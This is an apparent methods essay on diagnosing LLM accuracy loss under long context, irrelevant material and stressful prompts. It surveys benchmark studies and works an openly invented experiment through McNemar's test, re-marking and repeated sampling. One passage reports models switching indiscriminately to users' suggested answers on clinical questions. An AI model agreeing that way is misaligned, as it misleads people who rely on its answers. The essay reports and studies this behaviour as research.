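The nonsense experiment doesn't separate the length of the text from its content. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to do this by placing filler between the information a model needed and the question about it. Retrieval here means finding text in the prompt, not recalling a fact from the weights. They measured it by asking the model, in a separate run, to recite the information and the question, and accepted only exact copies.

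Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly when filler extended them to 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. The filler was essays, which could have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell. In one example, a model received the equations x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 spaces. It repeated the equations correctly, then wrote that it didn't have the value of x2.

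Finally, Du and colleagues masked the filler so that the model gave it no attention. The only remaining difference was the distance between the information and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 66.5% on GSM8K and from 62.8% to 41.7% on MMLU. Competition for attention can't explain these losses, because the filler received none. They suggest that training had prepared the model poorly for such distances.

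The paper doesn't describe grading answers by meaning, so format errors may account for some of the loss. A Claude Sonnet model's result looks suspicious for this reason. Its MMLU score fell 67.6 points, from 82.2% without filler to 14.6% with 30,000 spaces, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many responses must have failed to name an option, or the scoring program must have misread them. GPT-4o lost only 1.0 point in the same test, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. Length alone clearly impaired the two small open models, but the evidence for larger ones is mixed.

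Mistral 7B recovered most of the loss when it first recited the relevant text from the long prompt, then solved the problem in a short prompt containing only the recited text and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of filler essays, this raised its GSM8K score from 35.5% to 66.7%. Recitation helped a little even without filler, raising the score from 70.6% to 76.2%, so not all of the improvement came from shortening the prompt.

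### Irrelevant and misleading material

Experiments on irrelevant material began with much shorter additions. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) added single irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems. Repeating the added sentence in its working could cause a model to answer wrongly, even when it didn't use the sentence's number in the calculation. Models did better when the worked examples in the prompt also contained irrelevant sentences, so they could learn to ignore them.

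In *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) placed encyclopedia pages, financial statements and news articles after GSM8K problems, filling up to 90% of the model's context window. Across ten models, accuracy fell by an average of 55.9 points. GPT-4o lost 62.5 points, while o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, lost only 3.6. The prompt introduced the documents as context the model "may find useful", which may have encouraged models to use them.

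When the program couldn't find a final answer, Chatziveroglou and colleagues read the response themselves, so strict marking is unlikely to have caused most of the drop. But the models failed to respond properly about 30% of the time, often repeating text until they reached the length limit. One model, asked how many apps Travis had on his tablet, wrote about an American military medal and the International Date Line. Llama 3.1 8B never answered, so its 75-point loss doesn't show whether it could still do the arithmetic. Across the models, non-responses could explain at most about 30 of the 56 points lost, and wrong answers must account for the rest.

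The loss hardly depended on how many steps a problem required. If the documents mainly caused independent errors at each step, the loss should have been larger on longer problems. The result fits better with a failure to start on the right task, which would affect short and long problems alike.

Odd instructions, such as "Add the name of a color before every adjective", lowered accuracy by only 8.5 points on average. Each model attempted 56 problems once per condition, with a different random sample each time. If a model solves about 85% of the problems, the difference between two samples has a standard error of about 7 points, so many of the smaller drops could be due to chance. Some instructions helped. One model answered a problem about walking distances with only a number, 11, which was wrong. When told to end every sentence with an exclamation mark, it wrote out its working and reached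 the correct answer, 13.

Some newer reasoning models lack o1-preview's resistance. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on 11 datasets, adding a random document, an unrelated chat history or a "hard negative" to the prompt. A hard negative is a text that a model wrote to look relevant to the question without helping to answer it. The table shows accuracy for two of the models. MuSiQue requires combining facts from several documents, AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, and GPQA tests both scientific knowledge and reasoning.

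| Model and dataset | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MuSiQue | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIME 2025 | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPQA | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MuSiQue | 80.0 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 81.6 | 76.5 | 76.7 | 76.3 |

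Hard negatives caused the largest losses in some cases, but these losses are difficult to interpret because a text that resembles the source of an answer may suggest a wrong one, which the model may accept. Random documents give clearer evidence of interference, and with them Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a substantial 12 points on GPQA. Lee and colleagues used each dataset's own scoring method rather than marking every answer by meaning, so a change in answer format may have contributed to the loss.

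Their largest figure, a fall of 80.6% for a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, depends heavily on how they averaged scores across the datasets. They used the harmonic mean, which one very low score can pull down sharply, and the model scored 0.8% on one dataset. With an ordinary average, the fall is about 45%. They also found that models paid disproportionate attention to distractors, especially when answering incorrectly. This fits the idea of competition for attention but doesn't prove that the extra attention caused the errors.

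Two benchmarks of multi-step logic compare the effects of content and length more precisely. In *QMFOL* (2026), Qwen3 32B solved 76.74% of the problems without distractors, and adding 20 irrelevant rules lowered its accuracy by 26.39%. With a longer prompt but none of those rules, it solved 75.69%. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most open models stayed accurate with 32 irrelevant rules, and several made no errors with 128, but a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model fell to 65% accuracy with 64 rules. Both papers report answer accuracy rather than semantic marking. Their prompts are far shorter than Du's, so they don't contradict his finding that tens of thousands of tokens can impair performance through length alone.

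Finding where a model's reasoning goes wrong requires checking its steps as well as its final answer. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) builds arithmetic problems from a graph of quantities with one correct path to the answer. Quantities off the path are distractors, and a program checks each step of the model's working against the path. This can show whether the model used an irrelevant quantity or made an arithmetic mistake later.

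### Losing the place and breaking the rules

*Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) separates such errors in the most detail, using a task that requires no factual knowledge. Models received a text of random words and a list of rules, each specifying one word to replace and its replacement. They had to copy the text and make every replacement. Kutomanov varied the text's length, the number of rules and the share of words that needed replacing, which he calls the density.

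A program aligned each response with the correct output word by word, as programs for comparing DNA sequences do. If a model copied lines 1 to 4, repeated lines 2 to 4 and then continued, the program counted the repetition as inserted text and still matched the later lines. It also ignored introductory phrases, so they did not lower the score. The marking was rule-based rather than semantic, but the task was to produce the exact output.

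The alignment gives three measures. Synchronization, *S*, is the share of positions at which the response and the correct output correspond. It falls when the model skips, repeats or invents text. Rule execution, *H*, is the probability that a word gets its correct replacement, given that the model has kept its place. The misfire rate, *F*, is the probability that a replacement word appears where no rule called for one. If *π* is the density, the expected share of correct positions is

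S × [πH + (1 − π)(1 − F)].

In an earlier set of tests on GPT-4o mini, many of them with very heavy loads, the output no longer corresponded to the text at 33% of positions. Where the model had kept its place, it broke only about 5% of the rules and made errors on 0.7% of the other words. Kutomanov had first marked these responses line by line, checking only the words to which a rule applied. At most 16% of the failures he recorded this way were wrong replacements made while the model had kept its place. The rest came from the model losing its place or the method failing to match lines correctly, so an investigator could easily have mistaken them for an inability to apply the rules.

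Kutomanov then measured seven models. The table gives the number of rules and the response length in words at which the probability of executing a rule falls to 50%. The last two columns show the factor by which the odds of each error multiply when the density rises from its lowest value to every word. Asterisks mark estimates beyond the range he measured.

| Model | Rules | Words | Odds of losing place | Odds of a wrong replacement |
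|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.4 | 18,382* | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 5.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23.5 | 169,628* | 5.7 × 10¹² | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14.6 | 932 | 100 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 18.8 | 4,524 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 0.013 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 10.0 | 197 | 16,861 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 34.3 | 842 | 2.8 × 10⁷ | 69 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 17.0 | 39,459 | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 3.3 |

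In all seven models, synchronization worsened later in the response and as density rose. Rule execution also worsened later in the response, and for rules further down the list. Misfires became more common as density rose. Other effects varied. Replacing every word made both Gemini models more likely to lose their place but less likely to make a wrong replacement, so a single accuracy score would hide two opposite changes. They may lose their place more often at full density because no unchanged words remain to help them match their response to the source.

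Some of these failures lead to more failures later in the same answer. Kutomanov cites an experiment in which models writing long answers got only about half of the later items right once 15% of the earlier ones were wrong.

These results are strong evidence that load can impair processing itself, but they are not about factual recall or stress. The text is random, so the model has nothing to recall from training. Adding rules also changes the correct output, which a stress prompt must not do. To study stress with this method, an investigator could keep the text and rules fixed, add either a threat or neutral text of the same length, and compare the three measures between the two prompts.

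### Aptitude and unreliability

A model may still be able to do a task but succeed less often. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) measured this by running each conversation ten times. They split 600 instructions for six tasks, including programming and arithmetic, into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. For example, the user first asked how long Jay needed to prepare for a snowball fight, and only later said how many snowballs he made per hour and how many melted.

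Across 15 models, scores averaged 39% lower when the user gave the instruction in pieces over several turns than when the user gave it all at once. When the user listed all the pieces in one message, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording explains little of the loss. GPT-4o mini extracted the answers from free-form responses, which were then scored by a method suited to each task, such as running the code. A manual check found that simulation errors worked against the tested model in fewer than 2% of conversations. Most of the failures were therefore real failures of multi-step work.

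Laban and Hayashi scored each run from 0 to 100 and defined

aptitude = 90th percentile of the ten scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, and unreliability rose by 112%. On tasks scored only as right or wrong, the usual method of computing percentiles gives an aptitude of 100 even if only two of the ten runs succeed. A model that drops from nine successes to three therefore keeps its aptitude of 100, while its unreliability rises from 10 to 100. High aptitude means only that the model can still find the answer sometimes.

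Revealing information gradually differs from a stress prompt because the model has to respond before it knows the whole task. In one condition, which comes closer to testing interference from the history, the user repeated all the pieces in a single message at the end of the conversation. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, compared with 59.1 without the repetition and 90.9 when it received the same list in a fresh conversation. The earlier conversation therefore lowered its score by about 14 points, even though it had all the information. Laban and Hayashi partly blame the models' habit of answering too early and then relying on those answers.

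Models can also lose accuracy over several turns because they agree too readily with suggestions. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that 17 models lost accuracy on clinical questions when they received the possible answers in stages. Models that first abstained later switched to right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, which suggests indiscriminate agreement as well as poor reasoning.

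### Translating from an illegible instruction

A damaged prompt can also leave a model's ability largely intact. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) asked six models to translate 500 passages for each of three language pairs, and added more and more errors to the instruction. At the highest error levels, people could hardly read the instruction, and one version began "Reaajaky fgo trormm". The models still often produced valid translations, sometimes after trying to repair the instruction or decode it as a cipher.

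Schmidtová and colleagues used automatic measures that compare a response with a reference translation, so extra text can lower the score. The scores fell, but samples of the responses showed that most models' translations had changed little. The scores were lower because the models had added explanations, repeated the prompt or written phrases such as "here is your translation". GPT-4o mini was an exception, as its lower scores more often reflected worse translations, until the instruction became illegible.

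The names of the languages and the passage stayed intact, so the model could still identify the task. Corrupting the passage or a number in an arithmetic problem would have removed information the model needed. Models may not withstand every kind of interference, but the experiment shows that severe damage to a prompt and a large drop in score are not enough to infer lost ability.

### Sampling the same prompt many times

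To find out whether a right answer has become rarer or has disappeared, an investigator can run the same stress prompt many times. Suppose a model answers "Oasis" in 18 of 20 runs under a neutral prompt. If it answers "Oasis" in 5 of 20 runs under a threat, the threat has made the answer less likely, but the model can still produce it. If the answer never appears, it may be inaccessible or just very rare. With a true probability *p* of a correct answer, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is

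(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model gives no correct answer in 20 runs, its chance of answering correctly on each run, *p*, could still plausibly be as high as 14%. At that value, the model would get all 20 runs wrong 5% of the time. After 300 runs without a correct answer, the limit is about 1%.

The sampling settings matter as much as the number of runs. The temperature setting, T, makes each candidate token's probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the probability the model computed, so a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a right answer has a probability of 10% and a wrong one 90%, a temperature of 0.2 reduces the right answer's chance to about 1 in 59,000. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens. These settings can prevent an answer from ever appearing, so the investigator should use a temperature of 1 and exclude no tokens.

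Free-form questions work best for this test, because a model that only guesses on a four-option question will almost certainly pick the right option at least once in 20 runs. The test also needs several wordings of each question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses 30 paraphrases and five sampling settings per question, and counts knowledge as accessible if any variant produces a correct answer. A version for stressful prompts would have to keep the stressful text in every variant. Otherwise, it would measure stored knowledge again.

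A model may retain an answer even if it fails to produce it in many attempts. The probe that Gekhman and colleagues trained could recognise answers that appeared in none of 1,000 samples.

### What inaccessible knowledge would look like

To show that a stressful prompt has made knowledge inaccessible, an investigator first needs wrong answers that the model commits to. Refusals, hedges, unfinished responses and right answers in the wrong format don't count. The prompt also shouldn't suggest the wrong answers, since the model might only be agreeing with the user. One-step factual questions test recall most clearly, because errors on longer problems may come from the reasoning.

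The right answer must then be absent from many samples taken with the stressful text in place. With an open model, the investigator can also run Dingeto's recognition test. If the activations still mark the right answer, the model is failing to produce it. If the test fails on these questions but works on others under the same stress, retrieval has probably failed.

Finally, the model has to answer the same questions normally under a matched neutral prompt. If harmless text lowers its accuracy just as much, the cause is length or distraction rather than stress. The SimpleQA results come closest to meeting these conditions, since a judge marked the answers for content and nearly all of GPT-5.4's new errors were false facts. But the prompts in that test were nonsense rather than threats, and they made some correct answers less common without eliminating them.

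## A complete diagnosis worked through with numbers

In an invented experiment, a model answers 1,000 four-option questions twice, once under a neutral prompt and once under a threat of the same length that doesn't hint at any answer. A strict marker accepts 800 answers under the neutral prompt and 620 under the threat. All counts for this model are made up, and real results are given with the names of their sources.

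| | Right under threat | Wrong under threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under neutral prompt | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong under neutral prompt | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

The score fell by 18 points, but 220 marks changed. The model lost 200 right answers and gained 20.

### Testing the size of the drop

If the threat made no difference, each changed mark would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. McNemar's test measures how far the changes are from an even split. With *b* answers lost and *c* gained,

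z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 180 / √220 ≈ 12.1.

Without a real effect, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, so chance can't plausibly explain a value of 12. The 780 questions with unchanged marks don't enter the formula.

The test has several versions, and the choice matters when few marks change. Suppose a small pilot loses seven answers and gains one. The formula above gives a p-value of 0.034, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the threat has no effect. The exact version, which adds up coin-toss probabilities, gives 0.070. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares the versions in 9,595 scenarios and advises against the exact one because it misses too many real differences. The paper recommends either the formula above or the mid-p version, a compromise that gives 0.039 here. Dutta and colleagues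 used the exact version, so their non-significant differences are weaker evidence of no effect than they may seem.

McNemar's test doesn't give a range for the size of the drop, but the earlier formula for the standard error of a paired change does:

√(220 − 180²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0137, or 1.37 points.

The 95% confidence interval is 18 ± 1.96 × 1.37, or 15.3 to 20.7 points.

This interval is too narrow if the questions come in related groups, such as ten questions about each of 100 passages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error of a score on DROP, a reading-comprehension test. If the same factor applied here, the interval would run from about 10 to 26 points.

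### Running the neutral prompt twice

When the investigator repeats the neutral prompt, the model misses 15 questions it had answered correctly and correctly answers 15 it had missed. The score is again 800, although 30 questions were marked differently.

Real retests also show total scores staying nearly the same while individual answers change. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one run and 8 in the next, but gave the same verdict on only 11 of the 18. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) reports nearly constant accuracy over ten repeats of a benchmark, although small models answered only about 50–80% of the questions consistently.

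The retest suggests that the model would have lost about 15 of the 200 answers even without the threat, though we can't tell from it which ones. The 20 gains are close to the 15 that a repeat produces, so they are weak evidence that the threat helped.

Single runs are an unreliable guide to individual questions. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 questions to three GPT models 50 times each and compared the models in pairs. When they drew one answer per question from each model, 175 answers changed from right to wrong. Across all 50 runs, only 87 of these questions showed a substantial, reliable decline. They had chosen benchmarks on which the models often gave inconsistent answers, so the noise was probably greater than on an easy test. The invented experiment is weaker because it includes only one run with the threat, and some of the 200 lost answers might return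 in a second.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out that the retest is necessary even at temperature zero, because numerical differences and unannounced model updates can still change answers. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the behavior under study.

Repeats also don't measure the noise from the choice of questions, which Wang (2025) calls data noise in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. The interval of 15.3 to 20.7 points includes this noise because its calculation treats the 1,000 questions as a sample from a larger set.

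### Re-marking one side or both

Semantic marking shows that 80 of the 200 lost answers were right. In most of them, the model wrote out the correct option instead of its letter. Crediting only these 80 would raise the score under threat to 700 and reduce the drop to 10 points.

However, the strict marker also rejected 200 answers under the neutral prompt. Suppose 30 of these were right too, and that every answer the marker accepted was right. On 20 of those 30 questions, the marker also rejected a right answer under the threat. The other 10 were among the 20 apparent gains, so the model had answered them correctly under both prompts.

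| Answers re-marked | Neutral | Threat | Lost | Gained | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 620 | 200 | 20 | 18.0 (15.3–20.7) |
| Threat only | 800 | 720 | 120 | 40 | 8.0 (5.6–10.4) |
| Both | 830 | 720 | 120 | 10 | 11.0 (8.9–13.1) |

Re-marking only the answers given under threat makes form seem to explain 10 of the 18 points, more than half the drop. Re-marking both sets of answers shows that it explains only 7, less than half. One-sided marking also doubles the apparent gains from 20 to 40, because it counts questions the model answered correctly both times as questions where the threat helped.

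Medical laboratories face a similar problem when two tests disagree. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes using a third test to recheck 86 disagreements between two others. The researchers didn't use the third test to reclassify any result because it covered only specimens with a disagreement.

Format alone can explain almost all of a drop in score. Xu and Wu compared GPT-5.5 with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of following instructions. The newer model scored 3.9 points lower under strict marking, but only 0.04 points lower when both models were marked with looser rules about surface format.

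How a marker sorts failures can also change the diagnosis. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (2026) compares two judges of the same financial reasoning system. One judge recorded 47 fewer extraction errors and 37 more calculation errors than the other. Most of the difference came from answers that both judges counted as failures but assigned to different causes. An investigator should therefore have two markers sort a sample of the lost answers and report how often they agree.

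### What the other 120 lost answers show

The model refused or hedged on 50 of the remaining questions and answered 70 incorrectly. When the investigator kept the threat but required a choice, the model answered 40 of the 50 correctly. Correcting for random guesses among four options leaves about 37, so the model could still access the answers to most of the questions it had refused or hedged on.

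The model might have answered some of the 40 questions correctly even without the new instruction. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) cites earlier work in which models often switched between refusing and answering the same harmful request. Rerunning these 50 questions with the original threat would show how many refusals were stable. It is still unclear why the model got the other 10 questions wrong. It may have lacked access to the answers, or the new instruction may have interfered.

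For 30 of the 70 committed wrong answers, the reasoning trace reaches the right answer or the right option has the highest probability, so the model could still find the right answer despite the threat. It may have changed its response strategy, or sampling may have picked a less likely letter.

So there is evidence that the model could access the right answer under threat for 150 of the 200 lost answers (80 misread, 40 withheld and 30 favored in the trace or probabilities). Only the other 50, including 10 from the forced choice, might reflect lost access. They account for at most 5 percentage points of the original 18-point drop.

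In a fresh context, the model answers 195 of the 200 questions correctly. This adds little to the diagnosis. The model kept 785 of its 800 right answers when the investigator repeated the neutral prompt, and at that rate it would answer about 196 of these 200 correctly. In Dutta and colleagues' main experiment, eight models that responded very differently to pressure all recovered between 78.5% and 97.5% of their abandoned answers in a fresh context.

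### The 40 unexplained answers

In the other 40 cases, neither the trace nor the probabilities favor the right answer. The threat didn't suggest an answer, so the model can't have been agreeing with the user. But it would be wrong to count all 40 as inaccessible knowledge.

Ordinary noise probably accounts for some of these 40 losses. If all 15 losses expected from a repeat were among them, noise would explain more than a third. Others may have been lucky guesses to begin with. The same correction for guessing suggests that about 67 of the 800 right answers under the neutral prompt were lucky. The retest wouldn't expose all of these, because a model may make the same guess every time it gets the neutral prompt, but a threat could easily change the guess.

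On multi-step questions, the model may have retrieved every fact and then combined them incorrectly. The trace and the option probabilities can also both fail to show an answer that the model could retrieve.

The model may also still give some of the right answers, but only rarely. To check, the investigator could run each question 20 times with the threat in place. Random guessing would produce ten or more right answers only 1.4% of the time, so if a question reached ten, the model could probably still access the answer. Questions that stayed near five right answers would remain candidates for lost access. With an open model, Dingeto's recognition test could then narrow these down.

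### From results to conclusions

The counts below are from the invented experiment. A dash marks a pattern that the experiment didn't include or test for.

| Pattern | Count | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The stress prompt loses no more answers than a repeat of the neutral prompt | – | No effect detected |
| Harmless text of the same length lowers the score as much | – | Length or distraction, not stress |
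| The content is right but the strict marker rejects it | 80 | Presentation changed |
| The model declines, then answers correctly when it must choose under the same stress | 40 | It withheld an accessible answer, apart from lucky guesses |
| The model declines, then answers wrongly when it must choose | 10 | Cannot tell |
| The answer is wrong, but the trace or probabilities favor the right one | 30 | The answer was accessible; strategy or sampling changed the reply |
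| The answer is wrong, and neither the trace nor the probabilities favor the right one | 40 | Cannot tell without more tests |
| The model adopts a wrong answer the user suggested, with no sign of the right one | – | Cannot tell agreement from failed retrieval |
| The right answer appears more often than guessing predicts in repeated runs under stress | – | Accessible but less likely |
| The right answer never beats guessing under stress, and a recognition test fails on these questions but works on others under the same stress | – | Probably inaccessible in that context, if the model reliably knows it under a matched neutral prompt |
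| The model answers correctly in a fresh context | 195 | The knowledge is stored; cannot tell whether it was accessible under stress |

The last row overlaps with the others because the investigator repeated all 200 lost questions in a fresh context.

### When only text is available

Many investigators can use a model only through a company's servers, which return text. They can still repeat both prompts, regrade the answers, require the model to choose an option, sample many times and ask again with the threat in the conversation. They can't read or change the model's activations, and many services don't return the probability of each option. Li and colleagues could measure answer probabilities for an open model but not for proprietary ones.

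If the provider also hides the reasoning trace, the investigator can't separate the 30 wrong answers with signs of the right one from the 40 without, and the number of undecided cases rises from 50 to 80. Repeated sampling can reduce that number, but it takes many responses. Xu and Wu's 50 runs per question produced 135,000. They also couldn't set the temperature on the GPT models they tested, so an investigator can't always choose how the system samples.

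A refusal from a hosted model may come from the provider's safety filter rather than the model. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), two Anthropic models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, returned refusals on 56 and 69 of 100 public tasks. The provider's safety classifier for biological risk produced all 125. If a threat in a prompt triggered a similar filter, the refusal would not be evidence that the model was reluctant to answer, and an instruction to choose an answer might never reach the model.

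The provider may also change the system during the experiment. Sending neutral and stressful requests in random order prevents such a change from affecting only one condition. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that scores obtained through a programming interface don't reliably carry over to the public chatbot, so the investigator should also send both kinds of request through the same interface.

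### What a report should publish

Other researchers can check a diagnosis only if the report includes the following material:

- Every prompt in full, including the system message, with the exact model version, settings and dates.
- The raw output of every run, with any reasoning trace, saved before marking. Xu and Wu released theirs, so others can apply different marking rules without querying models that may have changed.
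- The marking rules for both conditions, including the judge model's instructions and the treatment of ambiguous answers.
- Separate counts of refusals, hedges, unreadable answers, cut-off responses and technical errors.
- The result for each question under each prompt, with the number of answers that stayed right, stayed wrong, were lost or were gained.

Researchers score missing answers differently, so readers need separate counts to convert one score into another. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts refusals, unreadable answers and technical errors as wrong. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of Australian clinical policy, excludes technical errors and unreadable answers from its scores and reports each separately. If the invented experiment had no refusals or hedges beyond the 50 already described, the strict score under threat would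 be 62.0% if they were counted as wrong and 65.3% if they were excluded.

For each question, *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends recording the extracted answer, the mark, the reason for any failure and the version of the scoring program. McNemar's test requires results for each question. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, uses unpaired methods when only total scores are public. In the invented experiment, having only total scores would widen the interval for the original drop from 15.3–20.7 points to 14.1–21.9 and hide the 20 gains.
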